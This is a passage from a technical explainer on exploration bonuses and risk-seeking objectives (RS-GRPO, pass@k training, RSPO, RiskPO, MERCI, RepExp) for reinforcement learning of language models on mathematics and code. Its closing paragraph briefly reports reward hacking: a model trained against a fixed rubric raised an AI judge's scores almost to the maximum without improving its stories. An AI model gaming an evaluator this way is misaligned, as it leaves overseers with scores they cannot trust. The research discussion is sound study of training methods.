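How often a task gives rewards doesn't reliably predict whether an exploration bonus will help. Malegaonkar and colleagues showed this in August 2026 using a grid with an invisible path. A wrong step sends the agent back to the start, but the path stays the same for the rest of the episode, so the agent has to explore and remember what it found. The table shows success rates over ten runs for RetNet, one of the memory networks they tested.

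| Task reward | No bonus | E3B | NovelD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for reaching the goal | 16% | 56% | 53% |
| The same, minus 1/128 for each wrong step | 0% | 55% | 57% |
| The same as the first, plus 0.1 for each step forward | 75% | 61% | 78% |
| The same as the first, plus a tiny reward for re-entering known squares | 7% | 55% | 53% |

When the agent was rewarded for steps along the path, it did well without an exploration bonus, and adding E3B made it perform worse. A reward for re-entering known squares was just as frequent but gave the agent no useful guidance, so E3B helped as much as before.

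The penalty for wrong steps leaves the best policy unchanged, yet without a bonus every agent learned to stay on squares it knew to be safe. Adding either bonus solved this. NovelD's bonus was only about 0.3 times the penalty, so it can't have worked by simply outweighing it. Malegaonkar and colleagues think the bonus was enough to stop the policy from getting stuck.

Exploration also has to reveal information the agent can use. With an LSTM, an older type of memory network, E3B raised the success rate on the first task only from 14% to 17%. For an agent without memory, E3B lowered the rate from 6% to zero. In another task, the agent had to look for an object near the start and remember it until it reached a junction. This requires much less memory, and E3B raised the LSTM's success rate from chance (50%) to 98%. In a third task, the agent had to repeat a sequence that appeared on a fixed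 schedule. Exploration could not reveal anything extra, and the bonuses had almost no effect.

### Switching the bonus off

To check a trained agent, the designer can first measure its task reward without the bonus. In the example with the squared-error bonus, the agent on the risky route collects 9.36 per trip with the bonus included but only 8.5 from the task. The designer can then set the bonus weight to zero and continue training. If the agent switches to the third route and earns 9, it had explored enough and the bonus was distorting its policy. If it stays at 8.5, the bonus may not have led it to the third route often enough to learn that route's value.

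The second check compares the agent with the same agent trained without a bonus from the beginning. Both need the same amount of tuning and the same number of frames, including any used for a separate search. The Atari study tuned each bonus separately but kept Rainbow's standard schedule for ε-greedy exploration, which was still competitive on most games. The baseline should also include an alternative that adds little computation, such as NoisyNets or an entropy term.

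If the designer plans to use the bonus on many tasks, the comparison should cover tasks not used for tuning, including some where exploration is easy. With the same settings, RND scored more than six times as high as ε-greedy exploration on Montezuma's Revenge, but on Up'n Down it scored 22,559 while ε-greedy scored 38,976.

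## Risk-seeking and exploration objectives for language models

When a language model learns to solve mathematics problems by reinforcement learning, each complete answer is one run. The policy gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). A program compares the final result with the known solution and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. This method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, also works for code, where the program runs a set of tests. The reward depends only on the final result, so the model can earn 1 for a faulty argument that happens to reach the right number and 0 for a good argument with a slip in the last line.

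When rewards are binary, the success rate p on a question determines the whole reward distribution, so a risk-seeking agent cannot prefer a more variable answer with the same mean reward. A risk-seeking objective instead changes how much the model learns from each question.

### GRPO and the group average

Most of this work builds on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which replaces PPO's critic with a comparison between answers. For each question it samples a group of N answers and computes

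Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ,

where r̄ is the average reward in the group and σ its standard deviation. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, r̄ is 0.25 and σ is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. The update then works as in PPO, including the limit on how much it can change the policy. Many versions also penalise the policy for moving far from the model it started as.

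If the answers in a group are all wrong or all right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, skips such questions and also drops the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

### Better single answers, fewer solutions

Pass@1 is accuracy on a single attempt, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. Pass@1 can rise while pass@k falls. For example, a model that solves each of two questions 10% of the time has a pass@1 of 10% and a pass@32 of about 97%. If training makes it always solve the first question and never the second, both figures become 50%.

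Several groups reported such a pattern in 2025. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, trained five models with GRPO and tested them on six sets of mathematics problems. On Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, average pass@1 rose from 9.9% to 11.8%, but pass@32 fell from 27.9% to 21.0%. Three of the four Qwen models improved on both measures, but with more than 256 attempts they did worse than before training. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the policy from which training starts. A game-playing agent usually begins with a nearly random policy, whereas a pretrained language model already strongly favours certain solutions, which training tends to reinforce.

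The narrowing does not occur on every benchmark. In *Count Counts* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), GRPO raised a Qwen model's pass@256 from 70.0% to 76.7% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, but lowered it from 53.3% to 50.0% on the 2025 edition. Each edition has 30 problems, so these changes amount to two problems gained and one lost. The clearest loss was on Spider, a database-query benchmark that the model had not trained on, where pass@16 fell from 94.6% to 82.9% even though the accuracy of the model's most likely answer rose from 69.0% to 74.7%.

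Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *RSPO*, dispute the conclusion that reinforcement learning fails to improve reasoning. They point out that the usual training maximises pass@1, so a disappointing pass@256 shows a mismatch between the objective and the test. This explains the narrowing, but it is still a drawback for someone who plans to sample many answers. A better reason to doubt the conclusion is that pass@k rewards lucky guesses when k is large. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. A fall in a model's pass@1024 may therefore reflect fewer lucky guesses rather than fewer problems it can solve.

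### Deriving the risk-seeking advantage

Jiang and colleagues replace the mean reward with the entropic objective at a positive β. For one question it is

J = (1/β) log E[exp(βr)],

which approaches the maximum reward as β grows. To find the policy gradient, one differentiates the logarithm:

∇J = (1/β) E[exp(βr) ∇log π] / E[exp(βr)],

where π is the probability of the answer. As in an ordinary policy gradient, subtracting a constant from the weight of ∇log π changes nothing on average. Subtracting 1/β gives the advantage

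A = (1/β) (exp(βr) / E[exp(βr)] − 1).

In practice, the average over the N sampled answers replaces the expectation. The resulting method, RS-GRPO, differs from GRPO only in this calculation and in leaving out the division by σ.

The sum of the absolute advantages in a group measures how strongly a question affects the update. With 16 answers and the plain mean, which gives an advantage of r − r̄, the total is 1.875 for a question with one correct answer and 8 for a question with eight. At β = 8 the totals are about 3.7 and 2.0, so the harder question has more influence. At β = 2, the value that Jiang and colleagues recommend, they are 4.3 and 6.1. The total at β = 2 is largest for questions that the model solves about 27% of the time, compared with 50% for the plain mean.

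### Escaping a good but inferior answer

The gradient of expected reward can make the best answer less likely even when the rewards are known exactly. Suppose a softmax policy gives probabilities of 0.01, 0.90 and 0.09 to three answers with rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0. The average reward is 0.55, so the advantages are 0.45, 0.05 and −0.55. The gradient for each answer's score is its probability times its advantage, which is 0.0045 for the best answer and 0.045 for the second best. The best answer therefore loses probability to the second best. Under the risk-seeking objective with β = 8, the advantages become 2.55, −0.02 and −0.12, so only the best answer's score rises and its probability increases.

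Jiang and colleagues prove that for any policy and rewards, there is some β above which the best answer gains probability in the next update. They also prove that beyond some point, increasing β makes this gain smaller, so β should not be as large as possible.

The bandit test illustrates both results. The policy chose among 100 actions with fixed rewards and initially favoured an action with a reward of 0.6, although the best action had a reward of 1. With the mean-reward objective, or with β below 4, it stayed at 0.6. With β of 4 or more it reached 1, though very large values slowed it down. Fixed rewards and so few actions make this a favourable setting. A language model can learn only from answers it samples. If the right solution has a probability of 0.001, a group of 16 samples contains it about 1.6% of the time, and in all other groups a larger β doesn't help the model learn it.

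### Results on five models

The table gives averages over the six sets of mathematics problems for three of the models, as pass@1 / pass@32 in per cent.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | RS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 6.7 / 30.5 | 21.4 / 37.5 | 21.3 / 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 4.9 / 28.7 | 26.6 / 45.3 | 28.6 / 48.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 14.8 / 38.4 | 27.7 / 48.1 | 30.3 / 53.1 |

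Across all five models, RS-GRPO raised pass@32 by about four points compared with GRPO, and on three of them it also raised pass@1 by about two points. On a fourth model, Qwen2.5-7B, pass@32 on the 2025 AIME rose from 25.0% to 33.7%. On Llama, GRPO lowered pass@32 on the 2024 AIME from 31.0% to 25.9%, while RS-GRPO lowered it only to 29.2%. With very many attempts, both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama still did worse after RS-GRPO than before training.

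Five of the six problem sets have only 30 or 40 problems, so solving one more problem changes the score on that set by about three points. The consistency across models is more convincing than any single result.

Jiang and colleagues also compared the two methods question by question on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. RS-GRPO solved, at least some of the time, 8% of the questions that GRPO never solved, while 3% moved the other way. But it was less reliable on some easy questions, with 3% of questions going from always correct to mostly correct and 1% going the other way. This fits the change in the objective, which puts less weight on questions that the model already solves. None of the β schedules they tried gave a better pass@1 than a fixed β of 2, although starting with a large β and lowering it later seems a natural way to solve more hard questions while staying reliable on easy ones.

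### Training directly on pass@k

One can also use pass@k itself as the reward. The simplest version divides the model's answers to a question into groups of k and gives every answer in a group a reward of 1 if at least one of them is correct. Wrong answers then get the same credit as a correct one in their group, which Zhang and colleagues call "hitchhiking".

Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, largely remove this effect by averaging over all possible groups. Let w be the number of wrong answers among N, and C(a, b) the number of ways to choose b items from a. The share of groups with at least one correct answer is

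R̄ = 1 − C(w, k) / C(N, k),

and its standard deviation is S = √(R̄(1 − R̄)). The advantages are

(1 − R̄) / S for a correct answer, and

[1 − R̄ − C(w − 1, k − 1) / C(N − 1, k − 1)] / S for a wrong one.

With one correct answer among 16 and k = 4, a quarter of all groups contain the correct answer, so R̄ is 0.25. The correct answer's advantage is 1.73 and each wrong answer's is −0.12. Chen and colleagues tested whether the method works by accidentally rewarding wrong answers. They trained a model with 10% to 50% of the wrong answers marked as correct, and its performance got worse.

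RSPO (risk-seeking policy optimisation), the method of Zhang, Gao and colleagues, follows more directly from the definition of pass@k. A question's pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and the derivative of this with respect to p is

k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹.

The gradient for pass@k is therefore the ordinary gradient multiplied by this weight. At k = 8, the weight is 5.6 for a question with a 5% success rate and 0.06 for one with a 50% success rate. Plugging in an estimate of p from the sample would give a biased weight, so RSPO instead weights each correct answer by k × C(w, k − 1) / C(N − 1, k − 1) and each wrong answer by zero.

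### Where the learning signal vanishes

The next table compares the total absolute advantage in a group of 16 answers, with k = 4 for the two pass@k methods. Only the pattern within each column matters, because changing the learning rate would rescale the whole column.

| Correct answers | Plain mean | RS-GRPO, β = 2 | RS-GRPO, β = 8 | Pass@k, Chen and colleagues | RSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
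| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.88 | 4.28 | 3.73 | 3.46 | 4.00 |
| 4 | 6.00 | 7.38 | 3.00 | 4.89 | 7.74 |
| 8 | 8.00 | 6.09 | 2.00 | 3.20 | 3.94 |
| 12 | 6.00 | 3.31 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 15 | 1.88 | 0.86 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The method of Chen and colleagues gives no signal when fewer than k answers are wrong, because every group of k answers then contains a correct one. With 16 answers and k = 4, this happens once 13 or more are correct. RSPO's signal reaches zero at 14 correct answers, while RS-GRPO still gives a small signal until all 16 are correct.

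Jiang and colleagues argue that the missing signal on easy questions limits pass@1. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the pass@k method of Chen and colleagues reached a pass@1 of 26.3% and a pass@32 of 49.8%, compared with 28.6% and 48.3% for RS-GRPO. But Chen and colleagues consider the fading signal a benefit, because in their experiments too much training on easy questions made the model stop improving. Switching off the signal for easy questions only delayed this, and letting it fade gradually worked better. Their mixture of the two methods, which shifts from the pass@1 advantage to the pass@k advantage as a question gets easier, outperformed pure pass@k training on both measures. This mixture keeps a small signal for a question with 15 correct answers out of 16, much as RS-GRPO does, so the two groups' results are compatible.

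Another way to recover pass@1 is to train on pass@k first and on pass@1 afterwards. On a collection of puzzles, Chen and colleagues raised the pass@1 of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to 12.9% with ordinary training and to 30.8% with the two stages. Much of the difference came from cryptography puzzles, where the model scored 1.2% with ordinary training and 96.9% with the two stages. The 32-billion-parameter model already solved 95.8% of those puzzles with ordinary training, and its overall score was only 1.6 points higher with the two stages (46.8% compared with 45.2%).

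The evidence for RSPO is less clear. Zhang and colleagues found that it beat the version with hitchhiking on five sets of mathematics problems, and that models tended to do best when the k in training matched the k in the test. They recommend sampling at least 2k answers per question. But they compared RSPO with a plain policy gradient, not with GRPO. Jiang and colleagues tested another pass@k method, by Walder and Karkhanis. For rewards of 0 and 1, its formula is the same as RSPO's apart from the constant factor k. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, this method reached 16.7% on pass@1 and 36.6% on pass@32, worse than GRPO on both.

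Jiang and colleagues attribute this failure to the lack of negative advantages, which they say made the policy lose its randomness quickly. Zhang and colleagues regard the same property as stabilizing, and in their runs a larger k kept the policy more random. Different baselines and training settings may explain the disagreement. Until someone compares RSPO with GRPO under the same conditions, RS-GRPO or the method of Chen and colleagues is a safer choice.

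### Entropy collapse and RiskPO

During training, the entropy of a language model's policy often falls sharply, and repeated samples become nearly identical. This is entropy collapse. Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *RiskPO*, show that for a small update with learning rate η, the change in entropy is approximately

−η × Cov(log π, A),

the negative of the covariance between an answer's log-probability and its advantage. Entropy falls when training reinforces answers that were already likely. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.90 and one wrong answer has the rest, raising the correct one to 0.95 lowers the entropy from 0.33 to 0.20. If the correct answer starts at 0.10, raising it to 0.15 increases the entropy from 0.33 to 0.42.

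Ren and colleagues conclude that the objective should be averse to risk, whereas RS-GRPO uses a risk-seeking one. Their method, RiskPO, combines the answers to five different questions into a bundle and adds up the rewards to get a score R from 0 to 5. It tracks the 20% and 80% quantiles of these scores, q₂₀ and q₈₀, and gives all the answers in a bundle the advantage

A = clip(R, q₂₀, q₈₀) − q₈₀ − (1 + ω) max(q₂₀ − R, 0),

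where clip limits R to the range between the two quantiles. The parameter ω puts extra weight on the worst fifth of bundles, and the best fifth have an advantage of zero.

A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with RiskPO averaged 46.7% on six sets of hard mathematics problems, compared with 43.9% for DAPO and 40.4% for GRPO. Three more correct answers on the two AIME sets account for about 60% of the lead over DAPO. RiskPO's entropy stayed well above GRPO's. A risk-seeking version that emphasised the best bundles lost entropy quickly. After step 50, its accuracy on easier problems rose only from 52% to 54%, while the risk-averse version's rose from 52% to 56%.

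The proof that RiskPO preserves more entropy depends on the assumption that, among its answers to the same question, the model is especially confident about both the best and the worst. To support this assumption, Ren and colleagues plotted the model's confidence against its average reward on different questions. The plot shows that the model is confident on both easy and hard questions, but it doesn't show how confidence varies among answers to the same question.

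### Whether the two approaches conflict

RS-GRPO seeks risk among the answers to one question. With rewards of 0 and 1, its objective for that question equals

(1/β) log(1 + (exp(β) − 1)p).

This curve rises steeply when p is small and flattens as p approaches 1, so increasing p on a hard question is worth more than the same increase on an easy one. Economists would call such a curve risk-averse. A policy that solves each of two questions half the time has the same 50% average accuracy as a policy that always solves one and never the other, but at β = 2 the former scores 0.72 and the latter 0.50. Pass@k also gives the former a higher score, with 94% against 50% at k = 4.

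RS-GRPO thus seeks risk within a question and avoids it across questions. This agrees with the aim of RiskPO, which is also meant to make the model work on its weakest questions. RiskPO's risk-seeking version failed, but it favours bundles in which the model already does well, so its failure is not evidence against RS-GRPO. Jiang and colleagues also measured entropy directly. It was lowest with the plain mean but did not rise steadily with β, so they consider it an imperfect measure of exploration.

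RiskPO may not do what its designers intended, however. The questions in a bundle are chosen at random, so the answer to one is independent of the answers to the other four. On average, getting a question right improves the bundle's advantage by the same amount whether the question is easy or hard. Before clipping, the expected RiskPO update therefore points in the same direction as the update for the plain mean. In the example with two policies, bundles have the same distribution of scores under both, so any risk measure applied to those scores gives both policies the same value.

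RiskPO's benefits must then have some other source, possibly the fact that its advantages are never positive. If q₂₀ is 1 and q₈₀ is 4, a correct answer in a bundle with four wrong ones gets an advantage of −3, while a wrong answer in a bundle with four correct ones gets 0. If a lack of negative advantages makes entropy collapse, as Jiang and colleagues suspect, a lack of positive ones might preserve it. RiskPO also differs from GRPO in that it doesn't divide by σ and clips updates differently. The results of Ren and colleagues are compatible with this reading. The average training reward was almost the same under GRPO and RiskPO, and without bundles RiskPO averaged 65.8% on the easier problems, slightly below GRPO's 66.6%.

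A real conflict would arise if a designer applied CVaR to the answers to a single question. When the model is right half the time, the worst fifth of its answers are all wrong, and they would still all be wrong after a small improvement. The model would therefore learn nothing from the question, because of the blindness to success described earlier. The two approaches could also conflict when rewards are graded. Zhang and colleagues compare a policy that always earns 6 with one that earns 0 or 10 with equal probability. The first has the higher mean, but the second has the higher expected maximum over two attempts, 7.5, so seeking risk among answers means accepting more bad ones in this case.

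### Rewarding novel answers

All the objectives in the table have a total of zero when every sampled answer is wrong. An exploration bonus can in principle provide a signal in that case by rewarding answers that differ from earlier ones. An entropy term is the simplest candidate, but Chen and colleagues found it hard to tune. The model collapsed with a weight of 0.005, and smaller weights gave worse results than pass@k training.

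*Count Counts* presents MERCI, a method that adapts pseudo-counts to text. A small network attached to a second copy of the language model learns to predict random coin flips. Each time a piece of text appears, the network's target is a new list of 20 numbers, each randomly +1 or −1. After n appearances, the best prediction is the average of the n lists, and the mean square of that average is about 1/n. The mean square of the network's output is therefore close to 1 for new text and about 0.25 after four appearances. The network also generalises to similar text, which matters because long answers almost never repeat exactly.

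Zhang and colleagues found that the network also gave high values to irrelevant program code, so MERCI has several safeguards against rewarding novelty for its own sake. It keeps only the tokens with the highest values, drops isolated ones, and removes code and meaningless repetition. It divides the total by the length of the answer, so padding an answer does not raise its bonus. The bonus can increase a correct answer's advantage or reduce a wrong answer's penalty by at most a set fraction. If that fraction is 0.5, a wrong answer's advantage of −0.58 can rise to at most −0.29, so it stays negative.

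Because MERCI's bonus is capped at a fraction of the GRPO advantage, it is zero when all the answers are wrong, since their advantages are zero. MERCI therefore adds nothing on the questions where exploration is most needed. It can only change how much the model learns from questions it sometimes solves.

Adding MERCI to GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on mathematics from 40.5% to 42.2%, and adding it to DAPO raised accuracy from 42.2% to 44.9%. On the 2025 AIME, pass@256 with GRPO rose from 50% to 60%, or three more problems. On the Spider queries, GRPO had lowered pass@16 from 94.6% to 82.9%, and MERCI raised it only to 85.6%.

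CDE (curiosity-driven exploration), a method from 2025, gives a bonus for answers to which the policy assigns low probability and for disagreement among several value estimates. Unlike random network distillation, it needs no separate network to measure novelty.

**Hidden representations.** *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (Tuyls, Foster and colleagues, 2025) introduced RepExp, which uses the same kind of formula as E3B. Its features come from the language model's hidden states, averaged over the whole answer. In training, RepExp compares each answer only with the others sampled for the same question. Four answers with identical features get a bonus of about 0.25 each, and an answer unlike all the others gets close to 1. The bonus cannot exceed 1, which makes its weight easier to set.

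The algorithm adds this bonus to the reward before GRPO computes the advantages, so the bonus provides a signal even when all the answers to a question are wrong. But if GRPO then divides by σ, the weight of the bonus no longer matters for such a question. Bonuses that differ by a hundredth lead to the same advantages as bonuses that differ by a half, and the model learns to prefer whichever wrong answer is most unusual.

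Tuyls and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with RepExp and tested it on three sets of mathematics problems. On the 2024 AIME, 80 attempts from the RepExp model did as well as 256 from the model trained with plain GRPO. With many attempts, RepExp matched or exceeded the original model, while GRPO fell below it. With few attempts, RepExp lost a little accuracy. On AIME with up to 64 attempts, it also did slightly worse than a simpler method that gives extra reward for correct answers to which the policy assigned low probability.

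Tuyls and colleagues also tested the bonus without training, using it to choose which answers to check from a large pool of samples. For strong models, this reduced the number of checks needed to find a correct answer, but the weakest model, with half a billion parameters, gained nothing or did worse. The bonus also failed to help when they sampled at a high temperature, probably because incoherent answers have unusual hidden states too.

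An automatic checker limits the damage from such answers, since they earn no task reward. Tasks like creative writing have no such checker, so another model acts as the judge, and an unusual answer might exploit its weaknesses. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, found that training against a fixed list of criteria raised the judge's scores almost to the maximum without consistently improving the stories. Their method compares answers in pairs and adds a new criterion every 100 steps, which prevents the model from settling on one way to score well without needing a novelty bonus. The policy kept more of its entropy than with the fixed list, and it won 73.9% of comparisons with the untrained model, against 57.5% for the fixed list.
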